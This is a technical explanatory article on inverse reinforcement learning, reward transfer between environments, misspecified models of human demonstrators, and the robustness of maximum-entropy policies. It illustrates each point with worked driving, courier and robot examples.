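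The guarantee needs a penalty, such as entropy, that becomes infinitely steep as the probability of an action approaches zero, so that the demonstrator never rules out any action. Without this, two very different rewards could fit the same behaviour perfectly, and the strips would have no fixed width. Entropy therefore enters this theory of transfer only as an assumption about the demonstrator.

The bound's constants are enormous, though. With Shannon entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R / ((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the temperature. For R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is e²⁰, about 485 million. It grows as the temperature falls, because the demonstrator makes bad choices too rarely for the analyst to measure how bad they are. Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, replaces the exponential with a polynomial, so Shannon entropy,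 the usual choice, doesn't give the best guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that these are worst-case bounds and that better constants may be possible.

With demonstrations from only one environment, they can guarantee transfer only to similar environments. The bound on the loss is

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²(θ_max)

where D is the greatest distance between any two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but have no effect on the other quantity. The angle is small when the two sets of transition probabilities are close, so a reward learned on dry roads may still be useful on damp ones.

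The test of the two-environment result used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square too far. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. A stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased the second principal angle. The recovered reward then worked better in a south wind and in still air with the effects of the actions rearranged. The smallest data set had 1,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator and the largest had a million, which is far more than anyone is likely to collect from people.

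### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, an analyst can choose which environments to use. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change the weight of an object more easily than it can hire another skilled operator. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) work out how to choose the environments.

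The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is soft-optimal in every environment, and that the analyst knows the dynamics and the temperature. In each round, the analyst picks an environment from a fixed list, watches one or more demonstrations there, and re-estimates the weights using all the data so far. The aim is to minimise the largest loss across the list, where loss is how far the policy for the learned reward falls short of the best policy in true return plus entropy bonus.

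An environment is informative about a combination of weights if changing that combination would noticeably change the soft-optimal policy there. The information is the curvature of the soft value with respect to the weights, which is zero for potential shaping and for rewards in states the demonstrator cannot reach. For each environment on the list, the analyst divides the information it would give about each combination by the information already collected about that combination. The largest ratio is the environment's information gain.

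Suppose a driver's reward has one weight for tolls and another for ferries. Nine cities have only toll roads, a tenth has only ferries, and each demonstration provides one unit of information about the relevant weight. After one visit to every city, the analyst has nine units about tolls and one about ferries. Another visit to a toll city has a gain of 1/9, while another visit to the ferry city has a gain of 1, so the analyst returns to the ferry city until the totals are equal and then alternates between the two types. After 100 demonstrations, 50 are from toll cities and 50 are from the ferry city. Visiting the cities in rotation would have given 90 toll demonstrations and 10 ferry demonstrations, leaving the ferry weight much less certain.

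Information gain depends on the true reward, so the analyst has to estimate it, and early estimates may be poor. Villin and colleagues therefore have the analyst take each environment in turn at first, then switch to picking the one with the highest estimated gain. They prove that if this first phase is long enough, the worst loss on the list falls in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent reward directions the list can reveal, not on how many environments it contains.

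For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound on the loss splits into two parts:

loss ≲ (a term that shrinks as 1 / number of demonstrations) + (a constant) × g⊥ × B²

B is a limit on the size of the weights, and g⊥ measures how much behaviour in the new environment depends on reward directions that none of the listed environments reveal. If none of the cities had a ferry, no number of demonstrations would reveal how much the driver minds ferries, and the analyst's predictions for a harbour town could stay wrong. The second part is zero if the new environment depends only on directions that the listed environments reveal. Rolland and colleagues had already given conditions under which a reward that fits demonstrators in two environments is good enough for a third, even when the full reward remains unknown.

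### What the new environments showed

The main experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten in each training list. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations, measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. In a uniformly diverse list, a reward learned in any one environment transfers poorly to all the others. In an arbitrarily diverse list, some pairs of environments are much more alike than others. The losses below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

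| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Two-phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

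IRL from a single environment did worse than cloning on both kinds of list, by more than 20%, a difference far larger than the standard errors (below 0.2). Re-optimising the reward in each new environment produced worse behaviour than reusing a policy learned elsewhere, even though this step is supposed to give IRL its advantage.

A likely reason is that the experiment gave each combination of state and action its own weight, so the reward was unrestricted. A single environment leaves part of such a reward undetermined, and planning in a new environment treats that part as a preference. GAIL, whose discriminator makes a poor reward, was affected most, even though Villin and colleagues re-optimised its reward in each new environment too.

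On the uniformly diverse list, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments. Taking them in rotation cut the loss of single-environment IRL from 18.18 to 3.15, and choosing them carefully lowered it only to 2.93. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate demonstrators in many environments, reached a loss of 4.91 without inferring a reward to re-optimise, so learning across environments explains more of this result than the difference between rewards and policies does.

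Choosing environments carefully mattered more on the arbitrarily diverse list, where IRL with environments in rotation had a loss of 19.59, barely better than cloning from a single environment. The two-phase method reduced this to 13.63. Environment design, a 2024 method by Buening and colleagues that looks for environments where the current reward is likely to do badly, had a loss of 16.52. Omitting the first phase gave the lowest losses, although the theory requires that phase. Villin and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory overestimates how long the phase has to be. When they made all the training environments equivalent, every method did about equally well, so inferring a reward had no advantage over cloning.

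Another test used mazes with 49 squares and three goals, chosen from a list of 100 layouts. Picking the layout with the highest gain from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. The analyst often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. In an open layout, a soft-optimal demonstrator with nothing to gain moves completely at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

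That inference would be risky with people. Someone shut in a maze with no reachable goal might search along the walls or sit down, and the analyst would read either as a preference among squares. The demonstrators in these experiments were built to be soft-optimal, and the programs knew their temperature. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators by adding an error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal, but the main experiments test the method with an exactly correct model of the demonstrator.

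### Working with only one environment

Many analysts can't change the environment, but they may still know where they want to use the reward. That allows a narrower guarantee than one for every possible environment. Villin and colleagues describe such a result from *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026). It bounds the error when a reward is transferred from one source environment to one given target with finite data, provided that the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Data from a driver who never went near the harbour would not meet that condition for a job in the harbour district.

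In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli consider an analyst with no extra environments and no grounds for restricting the reward. They choose the policy with the smallest average loss over all rewards that fit the observed behaviour, within certain limits on the rewards' size. Planning for the worst of these rewards instead can make the policy too cautious, and the resulting policy is hard to compute.

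To find this policy, the analyst only has to compute the average of the reward functions, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid, and plan with it. This works because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them, so its average return over many reward functions equals its return under their average.

The result depends on how the analyst weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 can favour some demonstrator policies over others before the analyst has seen any data. They remove this bias by limiting the values of states and the relative advantages of actions instead of the rewards.

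When the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the rewards that fit differ only in V, the arbitrary value function. V has the same limits above and below zero, so it averages out and leaves β log π(a | s), up to scale. This is the copying reward that AIRL was designed to avoid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, and defend the reward as the best choice on average for someone who knows nothing more. For a demonstrator who is strictly optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for any other action there.

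They illustrated this on a ten-by-ten grid, where the new environment reversed the effect of every arrow, so that "left" moved the agent right. When it planned with the centroid, the agent tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares the demonstrator had visited. These simulations don't measure how well the method would serve demonstrators with known goals.

When the exits from the driver's street change places, the centroid policy turns left, which now leads to the motorway. That is a mistake if the driver wanted the village, but right if the driver had some reason to turn left. The original trips fit both explanations equally well.

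## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes?

The results so far that recover a reward from behaviour have relied on a soft-optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator is a person, this means assuming that their mistakes are random and independent of each other, and that a mistake becomes e times less likely for every additional β of value it loses, with the same temperature β for every decision. It also means assuming that the person knows the dynamics, plans to the end of the task and allows for their own future mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Orsini and others that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

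Real mistakes often repeat. Suppose a driver takes the old road every morning because he hasn't heard that a new bypass is open, and the bypass would be worth 2 units more to him. With β = 1, the model gives him a 12% chance of choosing the old road each morning, so the probability of his choosing it twenty mornings in a row is less than one in a billion billion. The model can explain those choices only as a preference for the old road.

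Impatience can reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose the driver who likes the village, with a reward of 0.85 for being there, has a discount of 0.3, but the analyst assumes 0.9. The driver takes the coast road through the village on 61% of trips. Under the analyst's model, the driver would take it on 65% of trips even if the village had zero reward, because the choice between two actions there adds an entropy bonus. An analyst who uses a state-only reward therefore infers a reward of −0.18 for the village, as if the driver disliked it.

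People also hold false beliefs about the dynamics. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites psychological research showing that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance. The paper models the second bias by raising the probability of each outcome to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2 and two possible outcomes, a person treats a 70% chance as 84%. If a passenger takes the ferry because she overrates her chance of landing near a café, a model that assumes she knows the true odds will overestimate how much she wants the café.

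Some demonstrators choose actions in order to teach, so their choices don't simply reflect their own preferences. Suppose a driving instructor dislikes tolls but wants a pupil to practise at the booths, so they take the two-toll route to the airport in half the lessons and the free route in the other half. The average is one toll per trip, which gives a fitted toll weight of zero and wrongly implies that the instructor doesn't mind tolls.

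Collecting more trips would not correct any of these errors, because the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward, which need not be the demonstrator's.

### Counting routes that are nearly the same

The model can mispredict behaviour even when people make no systematic mistakes. Suppose one route passes a lake on the left and nine nearly identical routes pass it on the right, all equally good. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one tenth, so it predicts that 90% of drivers will go right. But drivers who see this as a choice between left and right might split evenly.

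Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction that divides each trajectory's score by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

Here s(τ, τ′) is 1 for trajectories with identical features and falls towards zero as their features differ more. If the nine right-hand routes are identical, each of their scores is divided by 9, and the prediction is an even split between left and right. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5, and the prediction is a 64% chance of going right.

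In a test of the idea, 77 people recruited online chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group saw the same left path but three similar paths on the right, and 41% chose the left. Based on the first group's choices, the standard model had predicted 23% for the second group, and LESS had predicted 47.5%.

Of the 37 people in the second group, about 15 went left, while the standard model predicted 9. This difference is enough to reject the standard model at the usual 5% level, but it doesn't establish that LESS is exactly right, since the true share who go left could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The result also matters for inferring intent. Each right-hand path got about 20% of the choices, so the standard model would infer a preference of about 0.7 units for the left path, even though the first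 group, with one path on each side, slightly preferred the right.

Counting routes equally was an advantage on Ziebart and colleagues' small map because the predictions didn't depend on where the streets forked. It is a fault, however, when people don't regard the routes as different options. Two routes that share a first street and then cross different districts may well be separate options, but two that pass either side of a parked van probably aren't. The road map doesn't show which routes people regard as different. In LESS, whether routes count as different depends on their features and on how far apart two sets of features must be. Bobu and colleagues choose that distance automatically from a sample of trajectories, but an analyst still has to choose the features.

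### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which wrong assumptions about the demonstrator still let an analyst recover a reward that is good enough in the original environment. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies. The table assumes that the analyst has unlimited data and knows the dynamics and the discount.

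| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | None | None |
| Action by action, exp(Q\*/β) | Any, if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | Some, but with no simple description | Wrong temperature |

The action-by-action model, which Ziebart and colleagues criticised for depending on how streets branch, works better for a driver who chooses one turning at a time. Suppose such a driver takes the better of two turnings 60% of the time, then chooses evenly among three equally good roads. Each of those roads gets 20% of the trips, while the single road beyond the other turning gets 40%. The soft-optimal model therefore rates the single road higher than each of the three, by ln 2 = 0.69 units of reward, whereas the action-by-action model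 correctly identifies the better turning.

A wrong temperature is harmless in this analysis because it only rescales the reward, apart from changes such as potential shaping that don't affect the ranking. This holds only if the demonstrator's temperature is the same throughout, so it doesn't cover the earlier bypass example or a driver who chooses carefully on the motorway but carelessly near home.

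Neither model is robust to errors in the discount or the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to a standard size, and measure the distance between the results. The distance is 0 for rewards that give the same ranking and 1 for rewards that give opposite rankings. Whenever actions have any effect on what happens next, even the smallest error in the discount can produce a distance of at least about 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

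For example, suppose someone can pay 899 now for a benefit worth 1,000 to them at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.90, paying has a net value of 900 − 899 = 1, so with β = 1 they pay 73% of the time. An analyst who knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers a benefit of 989, only about 1% too low. But anyone who plans with that benefit and the correct discount factor will value paying at −8.9 and pay about once in 7,000 choices.

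A small error in the dynamics can have the same effect. If the rewards in the earlier ferry example were +1,000 and −1,000, raising the probability of the +1,000 outcome from 50% to 51% would change the expected value of a crossing from 0 to 20.

Both examples depend on large rewards that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might rule out such cases, but the analyst must be sure not to rule out the true reward as well.

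They also prove that a small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward that ranks policies in almost the opposite order. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the soft-optimal one. In the simplest case, a nearly indifferent driver takes the coast road on 50.1% of trips, the analyst estimates 49.9%, and the inferred preference is reversed. On the same roads, acting on the reversed preference would leave the driver almost as well off, but the distance measure does not account for the strength of a preference, so it counts the reversal as a complete failure. A reversed reward can still lead to bad outcomes elsewhere, as in the example of the good and bad places.

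### When a small modelling error stays small

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's true policy, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. Their worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. For any set of recorded continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

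The construction gives the demonstrator an extra bias towards the exact actions in the record, but only if the demonstrator has one particular reward. For example, if the recorded speed were 63.2 kilometres per hour, only cautious drivers would have an extra preference for driving at exactly that speed. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice because the construction tailors the bias to the data.

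For less contrived demonstrators, they prove the bound

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c is the least curvature of the log-likelihood as the reward parameters change. The reasoning is short if the data are unlimited. The fitted reward explains the behaviour at least as well as the true reward does under the same model. But no reward can explain it better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do, so the improvement is at most the divergence. If the log-likelihood has curvature c, moving a distance d from the best fit costs at least cd²/2. Therefore cd²/2 is no more than the divergence, which gives the bound.

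In the example of the three airport routes, the curvature is the variance in the number of tolls. If the toll weight must lie between −1 and 1, c is 0.42, so a divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of at most 0.22 in the weight. If the weight can be as low as −5, where drivers almost never pay tolls, c is 0.007 and the bound rises to 1.7.

The bound also requires curvature everywhere, and natural examples can violate this condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between. The earlier example with two cafés and a ferry also violates the condition.

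For particular biases, they bound the divergence itself. With A actions, rewards no larger than R, a true discount γ\* and an assumed discount γ, it is at most

2AR |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

This bound guarantees that the divergence disappears as the assumed discount approaches the true one, but it is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3 nats. A model that ignores the reward and gives all four actions equal probability diverges from the truth by at most 1.39 nats.

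Hong and colleagues' conclusion sounds more optimistic than Skalse and Abate's partly because they measure error in the inferred reward parameters, which Skalse and Abate do not. In the delayed-benefit example, inferring a benefit of 989 instead of 1,000 is a 1% error in the parameter, but it reverses the decision. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because some new environment can always amplify a small disagreement between rewards. They also assume that a single reward fits best, which is usually false according to Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues' result may be relevant to an analyst who wants to know roughly how much someone values a known feature, but an analyst who plans to optimise the inferred reward can't rely on it.

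Their experiments used three simulated grids with a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. They varied one unknown parameter at a time, either how much the demonstrator underestimated that chance or how much it discounted the future. The error in the reward rose gradually with the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and treated the pad's position as the unknown reward. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a single cloned policy on all ten people's games, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate as they mixed more of this policy into the model.

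That is encouraging evidence that partial improvements help, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to predict. An analyst without that policy has to guess what kind of mistake people are making, and a wrong guess may not make the model more accurate.

### How bias can reveal more than perfection

A demonstrator's bias can help an analyst infer preferences if the analyst models it correctly. Suppose a diner with perfect foresight walks to the best restaurant in town from wherever she starts. Her choices show which restaurant is best but not how the others compare. A diner who never looks more than four blocks ahead chooses a different restaurant in each neighbourhood, so an analyst who knows about the four-block limit can also learn how the lesser restaurants compare.

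Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour sometimes hindered reward inference and sometimes helped it, when the inference program knew the type and degree of irrationality. They then had the program assume the standard noisy model for every demonstrator, in randomly generated environments and a driving task. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between irrationalities. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. A program using the standard model infers that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one.

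So the earlier point that mistakes measure preferences holds only when the analyst knows what produces the mistakes. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for imperfect demonstrators doesn't remove this requirement, because it adds a transfer error proportional to the demonstrator's suboptimality. The guarantee is reassuring when the demonstrator is nearly soft-optimal, for example with a temperature slightly different from the assumed one, but the added error may be large for a person with a strong and persistent bias.

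### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's bias and reward cannot be inferred together without further assumptions, even by an analyst who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They describe the person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The analyst observes only the resulting policy, and for any reward there is some planner that would produce that policy.

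Suppose a driver always turns left towards the coast. She may like the sea and underestimate the traffic. She may want nothing and turn left regardless, or want to turn left for its own sake and do so rationally. She could also hate turning left and always choose the worst available action. Observing her in more environments may not show which explanation is right, because each can fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and others which implies that, with no assumption about her planner (how she turns preferences into actions), any policy an assistant follows on her behalf might incur at least half of the greatest possible loss.

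When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward. Any such program can also produce the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. Only a few more instructions are needed to turn that policy into the explanation "she wants nothing and does this anyway" or "she wants to do exactly this". These empty explanations are therefore always at most a few instructions longer than the simplest one.

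A preference for simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner and reward explain the behaviour, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back explains the behaviour equally well, and adds very little to the length of the program. For example, a driver who likes the sea and underestimates the traffic behaves the same way as one who hates the sea, underestimates the traffic just as much, and pursues the reverse of what she wants.

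Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the limits of this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but have no precise test for what counts as reasonable. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones, and support this with evidence about how much detail a description of human bias needs. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish the reward from its opposite.

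One reply is that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. Asking the driver whether she likes the sea doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. To interpret it, the analyst must assume that people usually mean what they say.

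The soft-optimal model is a normative assumption because it rules out a driver who pursues the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption because it also rules out systematic bias. They hope that weaker assumptions will be enough, and one approach they find promising starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

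## Are maximum-entropy policies robust to changes after training?

A designer who already has a reward and wants to train a robot with it may add an entropy bonus to help the policy learn better or cope better with changes after training. This choice doesn't depend on whether people are soft-optimal.

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published the best-known methods, soft Q-learning in 2017 and soft actor-critic (SAC) in 2018. SAC alternates between training two neural networks, a critic and an actor, as Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) explain in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*. The critic estimates Q(s, a) from recorded moves. Its target for each move is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, including future entropy bonuses. The actor is the policy, and training shifts its action probabilities towards being proportional to exp(Q/β). Alternating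 the two approximates a solution to the soft Bellman equations without visiting every state. The actor usually gives each motor command a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with one peak.

### Keeping several routes open

Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport. A deterministic policy always takes the same route, so it never arrives if that route closes. A policy that spreads its trips evenly across the three still arrives two-thirds of the time, whichever route closes.

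The maximum-entropy policy's advantage is in the worst case. If the closure is equally likely to affect any of the three routes, the deterministic policy has a two-thirds chance of avoiding it, so both policies arrive on two-thirds of trips on average. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) likewise distinguish robustness, which concerns the worst case, from generalisation, which concerns average performance in new environments.

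In one illustrative experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier across the middle of the usual path. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got round it.

### A guarantee against altered rewards

A policy's entropy in a given state is the smallest value of −Σ π(a) log q(a) over all distributions q. The minimum is at q = π, because any other q adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and q, which is never negative. With β = 1, the maximum-entropy objective is therefore

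E[ Σ r(s, a) ] + entropy = min over q of E[ Σ ( r(s, a) − log q(a | s) ) ]

Maximising return plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return when an adversary sees the policy, chooses a distribution over actions q, and replaces the reward r with r − log q. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved this in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, building on the forecasting game that Grünwald and Dawid analysed.

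Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0. The soft-optimal policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and its objective is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31. The adversary's best reply is to make both actions worth 1.31. If the policy instead always takes the better action, the adversary leaves that action's reward at 1 and raises the other's without limit, so the policy earns only 1.

The adversary never lowers a reward, because it adds −log q, which is never negative here. The original reward isn't in the set of altered rewards, and Eysenbach and Levine state that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on. Subtracting log 2 (about 0.69) from every altered reward brings the original into the set without changing which policy is best. The soft policy's guarantee is then 0.62, compared with 0.31 for the deterministic one.

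The adversary can now lower the better action's reward only by raising the other action's reward. The set of allowed changes therefore excludes lowering the better action's reward to 0.62 while the other stays at 0. Under that change, the deterministic policy would earn 0.62 and the soft policy only 0.45.

This matters for inferred rewards, which can be badly wrong. If the analyst has the two rewards the wrong way round, the soft policy earns 0.27 and the deterministic policy earns nothing. Subtracting a larger constant extends the set to include this reversal, but lowers the soft policy's guarantee to 0.19. The soft policy loses less from the reversal because it acts on the mistaken preference less consistently, but a policy that ignored the reward altogether would earn 0.5.

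Eysenbach and Levine find it somewhat surprising that a higher temperature makes the set of altered rewards smaller. The set shrinks because of the same constant as before. At temperature β, an adversary who chooses q evenly adds 0.69β to both rewards, so a higher temperature shifts the whole set upwards. If the analyst subtracts 0.69β to keep the original reward in the set, the set grows with the temperature.

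A designer may instead have a specific list of possible rewards and want the policy with the best worst case over that list. Eysenbach and Levine prove that some training reward always leads to this policy, but their proof uses the copying reward, the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, which requires already knowing the policy. They also tested an approximation that doesn't require knowing the policy, using ten problems with five actions and five possible rewards each. It achieved 91% of the best possible worst case, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for planning with the lowest of each action's five rewards.

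### A weaker guarantee against altered dynamics

The result for altered dynamics requires a different training reward. If the designer cares about a reward r over T steps, the policy has to train on

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a)

Eysenbach and Levine call this reward pessimistic. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, and the second term favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. The reward inside the logarithm must be positive, and the outcomes must have finite entropy. Computing r̄ generally requires knowing how random each action's outcome is, but if the randomness is the same everywhere, the designer can drop the second term.

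The adversary may replace the dynamics p with any p̃ for which the expected value, over the original trajectories, of

Σₜ log Σ p(s′ | sₜ, a′) / p̃(s′ | sₜ, a′)

is at most ε, where the inner sum covers all actions and next states. Writing J for the expected return plus entropy, the published bound is

J(under p̃, with r) ≥ T × exp( J(under p, with r̄) )

Eysenbach and Levine show that, for discrete actions, ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. They conclude that a higher temperature protects against larger changes.

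The published bound is missing a factor of exp(−ε) on its right-hand side, which should appear because the proof turns the limit ε into a penalty. In a task with one step, two actions, one possible outcome and a constant reward of 1, choosing evenly between the actions gives an objective of 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 under the original dynamics. These dynamics belong to the set the bound covers, yet the published formula gives a minimum of 2. Including the missing factor lowers the bound to 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The corrected bound still favours entropy, because for a fixed ε a higher J under r̄ gives a higher guarantee.

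But the guarantee can be very weak. Take a ten-step task with four actions, deterministic outcomes and a reward of 1 per step, where the policy takes one action 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three. For the set of dynamics covered by the guarantee to include even the original dynamics, ε must be at least 10 × log 4 = 13.9. At that value, the corrected bound guarantees a return of only 0.0007, although the policy would collect 10.

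The set also excludes changes that make a previously possible move impossible, such as when a road closes, because p̃ is then zero where p is not and the divergence is infinite. In an example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine note that the adversary has to increase the noise as well as shift the outcomes, because a shift alone would also have an infinite divergence. The set would therefore exclude a steady crosswind that pushes a robot sideways without making its movements more erratic. They acknowledge that their set differs from those usually used in robust control, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust in the usual sense.

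### What the robots did

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem for robustness to altered dynamics. In one, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole. Eysenbach and Levine then searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole, separately for each trained policy. With small displacements, both the standard and the maximum-entropy policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and at larger displacements neither did.

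Both policies had learned the original task, so the difference isn't simply due to one finding a better solution during training. Exploration may still have contributed, because an agent that acts randomly during training visits more positions and so practises recovering from them. Removing the randomness from the trained policy and repeating the test would show how much of the benefit came from that practice and how much from acting randomly afterwards.

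Eysenbach and Levine also moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps of the pushing task. Policies trained at several temperatures all did well when the puck wasn't displaced, but only the one trained at the highest temperature coped with larger displacements. On tasks where the robot's mass changed after training, SAC with a high temperature did at least as well as two methods that train against an adversary to make policies robust.

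Adding noise to a standard policy doesn't have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task with penalised red areas, the maximum-entropy policy behaved almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly once it had passed them. When Eysenbach and Levine added a new obstacle, this policy often got round it. The standard policy with added Gaussian noise also got round the obstacle, but then strayed into the red areas.

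The right temperature varies widely between tasks. It was 0.01 in the barrier test and 10 in a task where the robot pressed a button that appeared to have moved. This is partly because the effect of a temperature depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer can't assume that a value that worked on one robot will protect another.

A further test measured robustness to altered rewards on four standard control tasks. SAC achieved a high worst-case reward, unlike standard reinforcement learning. But the worst-case reward was r − log π, whose expected total is the return plus the entropy. SAC is trained to maximise this same quantity, apart from the temperature, so the result provides little evidence of robustness to the reward changes a designer is likely to meet.

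### An unknown task and another try

Randomness can also help an agent that doesn't know its task. Suppose a courier has a parcel that is for flat A with probability 0.8 and flat B with probability 0.2. The courier tries one flat a day until the delivery succeeds, but doesn't remember previous attempts.

If the courier picks the right flat with probability π each day, the delivery takes 1/π attempts on average. The overall average is therefore

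0.8 / π(A) + 0.2 / π(B)

Always trying A gives an infinite average number of attempts, because a parcel for B never arrives. Trying each flat with a probability equal to the chance that the parcel is for it gives an average of 0.8/0.8 + 0.2/0.2 = 2.0 attempts. The average is lowest when its derivatives with respect to the probabilities of trying each flat are equal, which makes p/π² the same for both flats. The best policy therefore tries each flat in proportion to the square root of the chance that the parcel is for it, trying A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Its average is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 attempts.

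Eysenbach and Levine (2019) show that this is also the maximum-entropy policy for a reward of ½ log p and a temperature of 1, since exp(½ log p) is √p. The result extends to longer tasks if some policy can produce trajectories in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, which may be impossible when outcomes are random. In a version where the agent must reach a hidden goal, it receives ½ log p only at the last step, according to where it finishes.

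*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) connects this result to generalisation by treating image classification as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the agent tries labels until it finds the right one. Limited training data can leave the agent unsure which label is right, so it faces the courier's problem. The maximum-entropy policy is best for an agent with no memory of its failed guesses.

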